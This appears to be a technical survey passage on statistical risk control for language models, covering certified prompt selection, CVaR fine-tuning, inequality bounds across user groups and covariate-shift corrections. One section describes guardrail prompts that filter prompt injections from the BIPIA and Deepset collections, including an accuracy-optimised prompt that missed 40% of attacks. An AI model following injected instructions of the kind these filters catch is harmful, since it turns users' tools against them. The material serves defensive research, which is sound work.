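Flan-T5-XXL came out in 2022 and CodeLlama-7b in 2023, so the toxicity and failure rates in these experiments are now of historical interest. The mathematics is the same for any model, but the number of prompts that meet the risk limit and the usefulness lost by imposing it depend on the model. No one appears to have published a direct replication of the chatbot or code experiment on models from 2025 or 2026.

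The closest use on recent models is by Jawad and colleagues, who study guardrails, or filters that decide whether a message may pass. Their guardrail is a general-purpose language model instructed by its system prompt to answer "block" or "allow". They measure risk as the share of attacks the filter misses and usefulness as the share of harmless messages it lets through.

Their first method, Certified Prompt Search, follows the same steps as Prompt Risk Control. A prompt optimizer writes 20 prompts from separate training data. The method then uses an exact binomial bound on each prompt's missed-attack rate, with δ = 0.10 divided by 20, to determine which prompts pass. Of those, it returns the one that lets through the largest number of harmless messages.

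They tested it with two OpenAI models, gpt-4o-mini from 2024 and gpt-5.4-mini from 2026, on two collections of prompt injections. A prompt injection is text that tries to make a model ignore its instructions. In the BIPIA collection, the injection is hidden in a document, and in the Deepset collection, the user types it directly. The table gives the missed-attack rate on test data, followed by the share of harmless messages allowed.

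| Model | Data | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | BIPIA | 0.06 / 0.84 | 0.12 / 0.86 | 0.25 / 0.88 |
| gpt-4o-mini | Deepset | none passed | 0.05 / 0.97 | 0.16 / 0.96 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | BIPIA | none passed | none passed | 0.17 / 0.86 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | Deepset | none passed | 0.09 / 0.99 | 0.15 / 1.00 |

Every approved prompt kept its missed-attack rate below the limit. But when GEPA, the optimizer that also wrote the 20 candidates, aimed only for accuracy, it produced a prompt for gpt-5.4-mini that let through 95% of the harmless BIPIA messages but missed 40% of the attacks. As in the chatbot experiment, the prompt that looked best on an average was unsafe when judged by the risk being limited.

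These results support the method on a fairly easy kind of risk. The loss is a yes-or-no decision with a known right answer, and the risk measure is a mean. The results provide little evidence of how well the method would bound the tail of a toxicity score for a 2026 chatbot that writes long answers.

### When no prompt passes

In four of the twelve settings in the table, the approved set was empty. An empty set trivially satisfies the definition of a risk-controlling prompt set, since it contains no prompt that could break the limit. An empty result means this sample does not justify launching with any prompt on the list. Either the prompts are too risky or the sample is too small, and these problems have different remedies.

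When no prompt passes, the sample size helps show whether the deployer needs more data or better prompts. The Deepset collection left only 149 attacks for computing the bounds. At α = 0.1, a prompt could pass only if it missed at most 5 of them, or 3.4%, and no prompt did so with gpt-4o-mini. Yet the prompt that passed at α = 0.2 missed only about 5% of the attacks in the test data, so with more examples it might have passed at 0.1 as well. BIPIA had 903 attacks, and at α = 0.2 a prompt could miss up to about 16.5% of them. All 20 prompts for gpt-5.4-mini missed more than that, so more data would probably have made little difference, and the deployer needed better prompts.

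#### Too little data

If a prompt's risk in the sample is below α but its bound is above α, the deployer can collect more queries, shorten the list of candidates or use a tighter bound. They can also avoid the correction for testing several candidates by choosing one on part of the data and testing only that one on the rest. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) does this for rules that decide when to accept a model's mathematical answer, selecting one rule on a development set and testing it at the full δ on separate calibration data. A rule passed in 12 of 20 partitions of the data.

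Splitting the data this way would help only slightly in the chatbot experiment. If 500 of the 3,500 queries were used to choose a prompt, that prompt could pass with about 6.7% of the other 3,000 responses over the toxicity limit, compared with 6.3% when all 20 prompts are tested on the full sample. The deployer would also have no second candidate if the chosen prompt failed.

#### Prompts or models that are too risky

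When Zollo and colleagues used Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, to summarize news articles, the bounds on its loss were too close to 1 to be useful, especially those on the tail. The model's ROUGE-L scores on two standard datasets, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, were about 0.15 to 0.20, so its losses were about 0.80 to 0.85.

More data could not have helped here, because a larger sample brings the bound closer to the true risk, and a true mean loss of 0.8 is above a limit of 0.3. The CVaR is never lower than the mean, so it had to lie between 0.8 and 1 before any allowance for sampling error. Zollo and colleagues conclude that an organization in this position may need to improve the model before deploying it.

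The problem could also be the loss score. ROUGE-L measures overlap with a reference text, so a good summary in different words can score poorly. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that ROUGE is not an adequate measure of quality. If people would have been happy with the summaries, the solution is a better loss.

Raising α until something passes is legitimate with Bonferroni-corrected bounds, but nothing in the statistics makes that level of risk acceptable.

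#### Writing new prompts

A deployer who writes new prompts after seeing an empty set needs fresh queries to test them. They also have to divide δ among the rounds they expect to need, for example 0.025 for each of two rounds.

Jawad and colleagues propose a way to keep using one dataset. Their second method, CRISP, rewrites prompts over 20 rounds. In each round, a language model receives examples of attacks that a prompt missed, or of harmless messages that it blocked, and writes a new version. These examples come only from training data. The search learns about the certification data, which supplies the final bounds, through a restricted procedure called Guess-and-Check:

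1. Compute an upper bound on the new prompt's risk from the training data. If it is above α, reject the prompt without consulting the certification data.
2. Otherwise, compute the bound on the certification data too. If the training bound is the higher of the two, report the training bound.
3. If it is not, report a rounded estimate from the certification data and charge this against a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the search stops.

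The search therefore receives very little information about individual certification examples and cannot easily adapt the prompts to them, but the bounds are wider. CRISP found an approved prompt in all twelve settings, including the four where the fixed list had failed. With gpt-5.4-mini on BIPIA at α = 0.2, its prompt missed 14% of the attacks in the test data and let through 85% of the harmless messages.

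Feedback did not always produce a better filter. With gpt-4o-mini on BIPIA at α = 0.1, CRISP's prompt let through only 58% of the harmless messages, compared with 84% for the best approved prompt from the fixed list. Jawad and colleagues repeated the CRISP search on 50 random splits of BIPIA with gpt-4o-mini. At α = 0.2, the search found an approved prompt in 49 of them. All 49 prompts stayed within the limit on test data, and their average missed-attack rate was 0.09, less than half the limit.

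### Training the model against tail risk

Selecting a prompt cannot make the model behave better than it does with the best prompt on the list. Someone with access to the weights can instead train the model to avoid its worst outputs. The usual starting point is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model generates responses, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This training normally maximizes the average reward, so many good responses can offset a few terrible ones.

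Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, published in September 2026, train for the CVaR instead. Let Z be the reward of a response, where higher is better, and let a be the share of worst responses that matters. The CVaR is the average of Z over that share, and it can be written as

CVaR = max over η of { η − (1/a) × E[ (η − Z)₊ ] }

where (η − Z)₊ is the amount by which the reward falls short of η, or 0 if it does not. The best η is the reward that separates the worst share a from the rest. Training adjusts the model and a small network that predicts this cut-off for each query, so that responses below the cut-off have the most influence.

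Earlier methods needed a separate model for every value of a. Liu and colleagues train a single model that takes a as an input, so the deployer can change it at any time. A setting near 0.1 is cautious, while one near 1 is close to using the ordinary average. Liu and colleagues trained on five values of a and tested on four in between.

In one test, Pythia-70M, an open model with only 70 million parameters, had to continue texts that tend to provoke toxic language. Over the worst fifth of responses, the average toxicity score was 0.46 for the original model and 0.39 when the prompt stated the desired level of caution. Training reduced it to 0.105, about the same as for a model trained separately for that setting. Training lowered the score far more than the added instruction did, but a model this small can hardly follow instructions, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well prompts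 work for a modern chatbot. Liu and colleagues also ran experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a larger model that can follow instructions.

Liu and colleagues also define CVaR differently from Prompt Risk Control. They take the worst responses to each query and then average over queries, whereas Prompt Risk Control takes the worst share of all outputs. Prompt B in the first example, with a loss of 1 for 5% of users and 0 for the rest, had a CVaR of 0.5 over the worst tenth of all outputs. If the failures always fall on the same queries, the CVaR averaged query by query is only 0.05, because no query has a mixture of good and bad responses. Training on the query-by-query measure therefore puts no special weight on the users for whom the model always fails.

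None of the method's theorems bounds the loss in deployment. One shows that, under certain assumptions, training settles at a point where small changes to the model bring no further improvement. Another limits how far performance can fall below the best this kind of model could achieve at values of *a* not used in training, provided that training came close to the best at the values it did use. Even the best achievable CVaR might be unacceptable, and the deployer would not learn this from either theorem.

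A deployer can combine training and selection. After fine-tuning, the deployer could treat five values of a as candidates, run each on fresh queries, and compute a bound for each with failure probability δ/5. The guarantee would hold regardless of how well the training worked, because it depends only on the validation losses.

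## Bounding unequal outcomes across users and groups

Two prompts can have the same average loss but distribute it very differently across users. Suppose four patients each send a question to a medical assistant. Every patient might get a response with a loss of 0.2 under one prompt, while the losses under another are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which also average 0.2. *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications* (Deng, Zollo and colleagues, 2023) shows how to compute an upper bound on this kind of inequality from a validation set. Its method, Statistical Dispersion Control, extends Quantile Risk Control to measures that are not simple weighted averages of the loss quantiles.

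### The Lorenz curve and the Gini coefficient

Economists use the Lorenz curve to describe how unevenly a population shares its income. Applied to losses, the curve gives the share of the total loss that falls on the best-off share t of users:

L(t) = ∫₀ᵗ F⁻¹(p) dp / ∫₀¹ F⁻¹(p) dp

Under the second prompt, the four losses add up to 0.8. The best-off quarter of patients bear none of that total, the best-off half bear 12.5%, and the best-off three quarters bear 37.5%. Under the first prompt, all patients bear an equal share of the loss, so the curve is a straight diagonal.

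The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the Lorenz curve, divided by the whole area under the diagonal. It also equals half the average difference between the losses of two randomly drawn users, X and X′, divided by the mean loss:

Gini = E|X − X′| / (2 E[X]) = ∫₀¹ (2p − 1) F⁻¹(p) dp / ∫₀¹ F⁻¹(p) dp

The Gini coefficient is 0 for the first prompt. For the second, the average difference between two draws, which may pick the same patient, is 0.2. Half of that divided by the mean of 0.2 gives a coefficient of 0.5.

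The Gini coefficient does not use information about who the users are. To compare two groups, such as men and women, the deployer computes a risk measure for each group and takes the difference. Using the median compares the groups' typical outcomes, while using CVaR compares their worst outcomes.

### Why the bounds need two curves

The CDF lower bound alone is not enough here, as with any measure that has negative weights. In the Gini formula, the weight 2p − 1 is negative below the median, and the mean loss is in the denominator. A difference between groups subtracts one group's risk from the other's. The deployer therefore also needs a lower bound on the quantiles, which comes from an upper bound on the CDF.

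Deng and colleagues obtain this second curve from the same limits b(i) as the first. The limits hold for any distribution, so they still hold when every loss is multiplied by −1, which reverses the order of the losses. For the original losses, this means that the true share strictly below X(i) is at most 1 − b(n−i+1), simultaneously for all i. The highest curve that meets these conditions equals 1 − b(n) below X(1), 1 − b(n−i) from X(i) until X(i+1), and 1 from X(n) onwards. With the DKW limits, this amounts to adding the margin to each sample share instead of subtracting it.

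A deployer who needs both curves to hold with probability 1−δ should use δ/2 for each. Deng and colleagues present the reversal as a way to avoid this split, but their proof covers each curve separately, and the two can fail on different samples. With a single validation loss, for example, the lower curve fails if the rank of that loss is below δ, and the upper curve fails if it is above 1−δ, so one of them fails with probability 2δ. With 500 losses and δ = 0.05, using δ/2 raises the DKW margin only from 0.055 to 0.061.

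### Bounding the Gini coefficient

Let Q⁺(p) be the upper bound on the p-quantile and Q⁻(p) the lower bound. Splitting the weight 2p − 1 into 2p and −1 turns the Gini coefficient into a ratio minus 1. Deng and colleagues then use the largest possible numerator and the smallest possible denominator:

Gini ≤ 2 ∫₀¹ p Q⁺(p) dp / ∫₀¹ Q⁻(p) dp − 1

This is valid but can be very loose, because it uses the highest possible losses in the numerator and the lowest possible losses in the denominator. A deployer can get a tighter bound from the same two curves by finding the most unequal single distribution that fits between them. The quantiles of that distribution equal Q⁻ up to some level and Q⁺ above it.

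The table gives both bounds for 500 losses, 125 at each of four values, using the DKW limits with δ = 0.05 shared between the two curves. The largest possible loss is 1.

| Loss values | Mean | Gini in the sample | Bound from the formula | Most unequal distribution between the curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 1.32 | 0.60 |
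| 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

The formula's bound in the second row is vacuous because a Gini coefficient cannot exceed 1. Even when all 500 losses are equal, the formula gives 0.57, largely because the lower CDF curve assigns the maximum loss to 6% of users. Berk-Jones limits assign the maximum loss to fewer users, so they should give smaller bounds here.

### Bounding the gap between two groups

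For a difference between groups, the deployer computes a lower bound L and an upper bound U on each group's risk T. The gap is largest when one group is at its upper bound and the other at its lower bound:

|T₁ − T₂| ≤ max( |U₁ − L₂|, |U₂ − L₁| )

Suppose a deployer wants to compare the median loss of native and non-native speakers of English, with δ = 0.05. Each group needs a lower and an upper bound, so each of the four bounds gets a failure probability of 0.0125. Suppose also that the sample has 400 native speakers, with losses spread evenly from 0 to 0.4. The DKW margin is 0.074, so the bounds on their median are the 171st and 230th smallest losses, 0.171 and 0.230. The losses of non-native speakers are spread evenly from 0 to 0.6, so the gap between the sample medians is about 0.1.

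| Non-native speakers in the sample | DKW margin | Bounds on their median | Upper bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.074 | 0.257 to 0.345 | 0.174 |
| 100 | 0.148 | 0.216 to 0.390 | 0.219 |
| 25 | 0.296 | 0.144 to 0.480 | 0.309 |

With only 25 non-native speakers, the deployer can guarantee only that the gap is at most 0.309, about three times the gap in the sample. With 400 people in each group, the two ranges don't overlap, so the deployer can conclude that non-native speakers have a higher median loss. With 100 or 25 non-native speakers, the ranges overlap, so the true medians could be equal.

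A group that makes up 5% of users contributes only about 25 queries to a random sample of 500. The deployer can deliberately collect more from that group, because bounds for a group only require a representative sample of that group's members. Comparing the tails takes even more data. At a failure probability of 0.0125, the DKW bound on a group's 0.9-quantile is vacuous with fewer than 220 examples, and the exact binomial bound is vacuous with fewer than 42.

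Deng and colleagues tested for differences between four groups of online comments: those that mention Black women, white women, Black men and white men. They scored the comments with Detoxify, the toxicity classifier from the chatbot experiment, and compared 50 ways of adjusting its confidence. The loss was the squared error of the predicted probability, and they divided δ among the 50 settings and four groups. With 100 comments per group, the Berk-Jones bound on the largest difference in median loss was 0.075, and with 200 it was 0.007. The actual difference was at most 0.0001.

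Deng and colleagues lowered these bounds further, to 0.016 and 0.003, by fitting the limits b(i) to the measure of interest. They used a small neural network to search for the limits that give the lowest bound, while requiring that all the limits hold together with probability at least 1−δ. They describe fitting the limits on one half of the data and computing the final bound on the other half to prevent overfitting.

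Equal medians were easy to achieve in this experiment because the medians appear to have been close to 0. The average loss was about 0.20, so most of it would have come from comments with losses above the median. Equal medians therefore give little information about whether the classifier's serious errors fall more heavily on one group. Comparing CVaR between groups would have addressed that question, but it needs more data.

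### The medical-question experiment

Zollo and colleagues applied the Gini bound to prompts for summarizing patients' questions so that a doctor can read them quickly. The questions came from the MeQSum dataset, which includes a human-written summary of each one. Falcon-40B-Instruct, an open model from 2023, wrote the new summaries. The appendix lists nine system prompts, which Zollo and colleagues tried with zero to three worked examples. The loss was 1 minus ROUGE-L, and a prompt passed if the upper bound on its Gini coefficient, computed from 500 questions, was at most 0.33.

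The prompt with the best average ROUGE-L did not meet the limit. The best prompt that did had a lower average score but more equal losses. Zollo and colleagues describe this as a clear trade-off between average quality and equality. They plot the results without giving the values, and they do not state δ or the number of prompts compared, so it is hard to judge how much the limit lowered average quality.

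Part of the trade-off may be arithmetic, because the Gini coefficient divides by the mean loss. A prompt with worse summaries therefore gets a lower coefficient for the same spread of losses. The third row of the Gini table adds 0.4 to every loss in the second row. This makes every patient worse off, yet the coefficient falls from 0.50 to 0.17. A prompt that gave every patient the maximum loss would have a perfect coefficient of 0.

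The problem is worst for pass-or-fail losses. If a prompt fails on a share q of tasks, its Gini coefficient is 1 − q, so a prompt that fails 1% of the time has a coefficient of 0.99. A limit of 0.33 would allow only prompts that fail at least 67% of the time, apart from a prompt that never fails.

The result also depends on whether one measures inequality in the losses or in the quality scores. Losses of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 correspond to scores of 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, which have a Gini coefficient of 0.125. Adding 0.4 to each loss raises the coefficient of the scores to 0.25. The first prompt therefore has more unequal losses than the second but more equal scores. A deployer who uses the Gini coefficient should at least also limit the mean loss. In one experiment, Deng and colleagues selected a threshold by the bound on the mean plus 0.2 times the bound on the Gini coefficient.

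#### Equal ROUGE and equal harm

Even if ROUGE scores are distributed fairly, harm may not be. One worked example in Zollo and colleagues' appendix is a patient's question about drinking alcohol while taking ampicillin, but the dataset's summary names amoxicillin, a closely related antibiotic. A model that copied this summary exactly would get a loss of 0, while one that corrected only the drug name would get about 0.14. ROUGE-L counts matching words in order, so it treats a changed drug name like any other changed word.

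*Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) found a similar mismatch in hiring. Language models summarized résumés, and a simulated recruiter used the summaries to decide whom to interview. Equal ROUGE scores across racial groups did not correspond to equal interview rates, so even a valid guarantee on the gap in ROUGE would not have revealed the discrimination.

### Measures that need no group labels

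Zollo and colleagues used the Gini coefficient because many fairness methods require demographic labels, which organizations often do not have and are sometimes prohibited from using in decisions. Deng and colleagues add that an organization may choose not to collect these labels for privacy or security reasons. Without them, it can still limit how unevenly errors fall across the whole population. *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (2024) is a case study of this idea on Twitter.

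Deng and colleagues tried the idea on film recommendations with the Atkinson index, another economic measure of inequality. The setting with the smaller bound on the index had more equal losses, and they report that this extended to subgroups by age and gender, although the method had not used those attributes. The index has a parameter that makes it more sensitive to the low end of the distribution. For incomes, the low end is the poorest people, but for losses it is the best-served users, so a deployer has to choose the parameter carefully.

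A low Gini coefficient does not rule out a large gap between groups. If half of the patients have a loss of 0.2 and the other half have a loss of 1, the coefficient is 0.33, whether each half is a random mix of patients or one half is all men and the other all women.

When the validation set has labels, the deployer can bound the risk of each group. Snell and colleagues did this with the UCI Nursery dataset, in which a classifier predicts the admission priority of nursery school applicants from family information. They split the applicants by whether the family's finances were recorded as "convenient" or "inconvenient", and used 500 examples from each group to bound its CVaR at level 0.9. For both groups, the truncated Berk-Jones bound was the lowest of those compared.

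These are separate upper bounds, so they don't show how far apart the groups are. For many purposes they are still more useful than a bound on the gap, because a deployer can close a gap by making the better-off group worse off, but can meet a limit on each group's CVaR only by keeping both groups' losses low. To guarantee both limits together, the deployer has to divide δ between the groups.

CVaR also gives some protection to groups that nobody has labelled. Snell and colleagues cite Robert Williamson and Aditya Menon's 2019 proposal to measure fairness with CVaR, because it equals the highest mean loss of any subgroup of a given size. If the CVaR at level 0.9 is at most 0.3, no group that sends at least a tenth of queries can have a mean loss above 0.3. This guarantee requires only the CDF lower bound, and making other users worse off cannot help a prompt pass. For a group that sends 2%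 of queries, the deployer would need a bound on the CVaR at level 0.98, and a few hundred examples are rarely enough to provide one.

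## Queries in deployment that differ from the validation set

Every bound so far assumes that validation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Zollo and colleagues give the example of a hospital that wants a language model to summarize doctors' notes. The hospital has no reference summaries for its own recent notes, but it can score the model on a public dataset of older notes from another hospital, each with a human-written summary. The mix of diagnoses changes with the seasons, so the recent notes may include more cases of flu or heat exhaustion than the older ones.

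Suppose 10% of the old notes and 40% of the hospital's own notes concern flu, and the model's mean loss is 0.3 on flu notes and 0.1 on all others. The mean loss is then 0.12 on the old notes and 0.18 at the hospital. With a risk limit of 0.15, the prompt would pass validation but exceed the limit at the hospital. Scoring more of the old notes would not help, because it would only make the estimate of 0.12 more precise.

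### What covariate shift covers

The hospital's problem is a covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of queries changes while the distribution of loss for a given query stays the same. The same flu note must be as hard to summarize well at one hospital as at the other. This excludes changes in what counts as a good summary, such as the second hospital's doctors wanting medication doses included. It also excludes a new scorer, model or prompt. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), switching to a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, with the same threshold for answering, raised the risk to 0.203, above the limit of 0.10.

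The old notes must also include every kind of note that the hospital will process. If they cover only adults, reweighting them cannot provide evidence about children.

*PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) addresses a different problem, label shift, in which the proportion of each correct answer changes but the distribution of queries with a given answer stays the same.

### How the algorithm corrects the bound

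Zollo and colleagues' algorithm needs scored examples from the old distribution, called the source, and unscored queries from deployment. It has five steps:

1. For each source query, estimate how much likelier it is in deployment than in the source. This ratio is the query's importance weight. Compute an interval for it, such that all the intervals contain the true weights with probability at least 1−δ_w.
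2. Keep each source example at random, with a probability proportional to its estimated weight.
3. Compute a CDF lower bound from the losses of the kept examples, with failure probability δ.
4. Lower this curve by ε/(1−ε), where ε is the width of the widest interval, to allow for errors in the weights.
5. Compute the risk measure from the lowered curve. The result is an upper bound on the risk in deployment with probability at least 1−δ−δ_w.

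In the hospital example, flu notes have a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4, and the others have a weight of 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. The second step, rejection sampling, keeps each note with a probability equal to its weight divided by b, an upper limit on the weights, which is 4 here. The hospital keeps every flu note and about one in six of the others. From 2,000 old notes, it keeps 200 flu notes and about 300 others, so about 40% of the kept notes concern flu, as in deployment.

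On average, n/b of the n source examples remain. The largest weight determines b, so a single group that is ten times as common in deployment as in the source data reduces the sample to about a tenth of its size, even if that group is small. The guarantee also depends on the random selection, so the deployer must make the selection only once. Repeating it until a prompt passes would raise the chance of error.

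#### Estimating the weights

The first two steps come from *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021). To estimate the weights, the deployer trains a classifier to tell source queries from deployment queries. If the training data contains equal numbers of each and the classifier gives a query an 80% probability of coming from deployment, the estimated weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

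Because the classifier may be wrong, the deployer groups queries with similar estimated weights into bins and counts the source and deployment queries in each bin. Exact binomial limits on the shares of source and deployment queries in a bin give an interval for the bin's weight. A constant, E, widens the interval to allow for differences in weight within the bin.

These intervals can be wide even with a lot of data. Suppose one bin contains 20% of 30,000 source queries and 60% of 30,000 deployment queries, so its estimated weight is 3. If the deployer divides δ_w = 0.05 among five bins with four binomial limits each, the interval runs from about 2.87 to 3.14, a width of 0.274. Intervals are generally widest for large weights, so the correction tends to grow with the size of the shift.

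Park and colleagues choose a threshold for which the guarantee holds under every combination of weights that the intervals allow. Their method met its error limit in all nine shifts tested on two image collections, while methods that ignored the shift or the uncertainty in the weights did not. Zollo and colleagues instead summarize all the intervals by the widest one. This gives a correction for the whole loss distribution, but one badly estimated bin loosens the bound everywhere.

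### Where ε/(1−ε) comes from

Let F_T be the loss CDF in deployment and F̃ the CDF of the distribution that the kept examples come from. At any loss value t, the two differ by

F̃(t) − F_T(t) = [ (1 − F_T(t)) D₁ − F_T(t) D₂ ] / E[ŵ]

Here ŵ is the estimated weight and E[ŵ] is its average over the source. D₁ is the part of the average weight error that comes from examples with a loss of at most t, and D₂ is the part that comes from the rest. If no weight is off by more than ε, then |D₁| + |D₂| is at most ε, and so is the numerator. The true weights average 1 over the source, so the estimated weights average at least 1−ε. The difference is therefore at most ε/(1−ε) if ε is below 1.

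Zollo and colleagues set each estimate to the midpoint of its interval, so the estimate can be off by at most half the interval's width. Using ε/2 in the same argument would give a correction of ε/(2−ε), less than half the size of theirs. At ε = 0.1, this correction would lower the curve by 0.053 instead of 0.111.

Without weights, the correction must cover the whole difference between the two distributions. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) bounds the extra risk under a shift by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. In the hospital example this is 0.3, the change in the share of flu notes. The paper's guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets, so the risk with a particular set can exceed the limit.

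#### Errors in the printed lemma

The result appears as Lemma 3 in the extended version of the paper. If G is the curve from the kept examples, the printed formula for the corrected curve is

min{ G(x) − ε/(1−ε), 0 }

This lower bound on the CDF is never above 0. It is valid because no CDF is negative, but every quantile bound computed from it would equal the maximum loss. The proof supports the same formula with a maximum in place of the minimum, which replaces negative values with 0.

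A sentence after the proof gives the probability that the risk bound holds as at least 1−δ. This should be 1−δ−δ_w, as in the description of the algorithm, because the true weights may also lie outside their intervals. The same sentence also reverses the inequality between the curve and the true CDF.

The version in the conference proceedings, where the result is Lemma 1, contains the same three errors. They appear to be slips in writing, and the argument is sound. The bound reported for the experiment is far below the maximum loss, so it cannot have come from the printed formula.

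### Why the correction favours the median

The correction lowers the curve by the same amount at every loss value. The table shows the effect of the correction without ordinary sampling error.

| ε | Amount subtracted | Highest quantile level with a bound below the maximum | Quantile of the kept losses that bounds the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.980 | 0.520 |
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.947 | 0.553 |
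| 0.07 | 0.075 | 0.925 | 0.575 |
| 0.10 | 0.111 | 0.889 | 0.611 |
| 0.20 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.750 |

At ε = 0.1, the bound on the median is the 0.611-quantile of the kept losses, which may still be low. But the lowered curve stays at or below 0.889 until the maximum loss, so the bounds on the VaR at 0.925 and the CVaR at 0.9 are vacuous. The chatbot owner who wants at least 92.5% of responses to have low toxicity would need ε below about 0.07, or about 0.14 with the smaller correction for midpoints.

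Berk-Jones limits subtract little near the top of the curve, but they cannot prevent this because the correction for the weights is added to what they subtract. Scoring more source examples reduces the correction only if their queries also improve the weight estimates. In the bin with a weight of 3, narrowing the interval from 0.274 to 0.07 would take about 15 times as many queries, or roughly 460,000 from each distribution. These queries don't need scores, but few organisations will have that many.

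### The red-team experiment

Zollo and colleagues tested the algorithm on a shift from ordinary to deliberately harmful queries. They took 40,000 scored source examples from the dataset used in their chatbot experiment, and 38,961 unscored deployment queries from Anthropic's Red Team dataset, in which people tried to make a model produce harmful content. They aimed to bound the median toxicity of Flan-T5-XXL's responses under one prompt, chosen beforehand.

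A small neural network estimated the weights from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each query. The researchers used five bins, E = 0.00001 and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov curve. They set δ and δ_w to 0.05 each, so the guarantee holds with 90% probability.

| Quantity | Median toxicity |
|---|---|
| Bound from the source data, without correction | 0.00078 |
| Bound with the correction | 0.01541 |
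| Observed on held-out red-team queries | 0.00083 |

The uncorrected bound was too low and the corrected one was valid. But the uncorrected bound was only about 6% below the observed median, so this shift hardly changed the typical response. The experiment is therefore little evidence of how the algorithm would perform when a shift greatly increases the loss. It is also a single result for one prompt, so it cannot show how often the bound fails.

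The corrected bound is about nineteen times the observed median. It is still low in absolute terms, and Zollo and colleagues note that it would satisfy a risk limit of 0.025. They do not report ε, b or the number of examples kept, so it is unclear exactly why the bound is loose, but the correction for the weights could explain most of it. If ε had been 0.274, as in the example with five bins, the median's bound would have been at least the 0.88-quantile of the kept losses. Toxicity scores are mostly near 0 with a few high values, so that quantile can easily be many times the median. Since the bound stayed below the maximum, ε must have been below one third.

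A low median is also weak reassurance about harmful queries, because the tail matters more here, and the algorithm bounds it worst.

The small value of E is another reason for doubt. Each bin holds about a fifth of the queries, so E adds almost nothing to the intervals. The guarantee then depends on all queries in a bin having nearly the same weight. This is a strong assumption with only five bins, since a bin with an average weight of 3 might well contain some queries with a weight of 1 and others with a weight of 6.

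### Weighting the losses instead of discarding examples

Rejection sampling throws away scored examples. Almeida, Bravo and colleagues (2025), in *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*, keep them all and multiply each loss by its weight. The average weighted loss over the source equals the average loss in deployment:

E_deployment[ L ] = E_source[ w(X) L ]

In the hospital example, the right-hand side is 0.1 × 4 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.67 × 0.1 = 0.18, as required. The deployer can then use Learn then Test on the weighted losses.

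Weighting works well only with a suitable bound, because weighted losses range from 0 to the largest weight. For the hospital's 2,000 notes and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin is 0.109 with weighting, compared with 0.055 for the 500 notes that rejection sampling keeps. Almeida and colleagues therefore use the Waudby-Smith-Ramdas method, which adapts to the variance of the losses. A common rule of thumb divides the sample size by the average squared weight. By this rule, the 2,000 weighted notes carry about as much information as 1,000 unweighted ones, twice as many as rejection sampling keeps.

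Almeida and colleagues also cover risks within a subset of cases, such as the error rate among the questions a model answers. They set the loss of every case outside the subset to α before weighting. The overall mean loss then exceeds α exactly when the mean loss within the subset does.

#### Results on fraud and images

Their first test used a dataset of bank account fraud. They divided it into three groups by the client's credit risk so that the groups differed only by covariate shift, then treated each group in turn as the deployment population and the other two as the source. The false positive rate, the share of legitimate cases flagged as fraud, had to stay below 5% with 95% confidence. They repeated the procedure on 1,000 subsamples.

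Ignoring the shift was too cautious for two groups, but for the high-risk group it let the 95th percentile of the false positive rate reach about 10%, twice the limit. Weighting and rejection sampling kept it within the limit in all cases but one, an excess of about 0.25 percentage points in the medium-risk group, which Almeida and colleagues attribute to errors in the estimated weights. Weighting missed fewer frauds than rejection sampling in all three groups.

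The second test used DomainNet, a collection of images in six styles, including photographs, sketches and paintings. A classifier had to return sets of labels that left out the correct one at most 10% of the time. The limit held for only two of the six styles. For the other four, weighting brought the error rate closer to the limit but not below it. Almeida and colleagues conclude that the covariate shift assumption was false, probably because the same features can indicate different objects in different styles. A deployer with only unscored queries could not have detected this, because testing the assumption requires losses from deployment.

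The chatbot owner's VaR requirement can be written as a mean loss of at most 0.075, where the loss is 1 if a response's toxicity exceeds 0.05 and 0 otherwise. The weighted method can test this without subtracting ε/(1−ε), but only by assuming that the estimated weights are accurate. Almeida and colleagues chose this assumption because they found no guidance on setting the number of bins or E in Park and colleagues' method. They also needed an upper limit on the weights and used the largest estimated weight.

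### Known and estimated weights in work from 2026

Several papers prove guarantees when the weights are known. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives a high-probability bound on the mean loss that depends on the sum of the squared weights. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also assumes known weights and leaves finite-sample guarantees for estimated weights to future work. It warns that capping large weights makes the estimate more stable but generally biased. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) extends weighting to systems whose own past decisions affect the data, provided that the deployer can work out the sampling distributions.

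Estimated weights can still work in practice. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) tested its method with estimated weights in simulations of three shifts of differing complexity, and error rates stayed under control. These results are encouraging for similar shifts but do not guarantee control.

Allowing for estimation error in the weights can greatly reduce how often a method certifies a threshold. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) considers a question-answering system that must answer at least a given share of queries, with at most a given share of those answers wrong. In 1,024 simulated settings, its method certified a threshold in 583 when it knew the true weights, but in only 8 when it had to estimate them. It made no false certifications in either case. Three methods without a joint guarantee under shift broke the requirements by a statistically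 significant margin in 40 to 662 settings.

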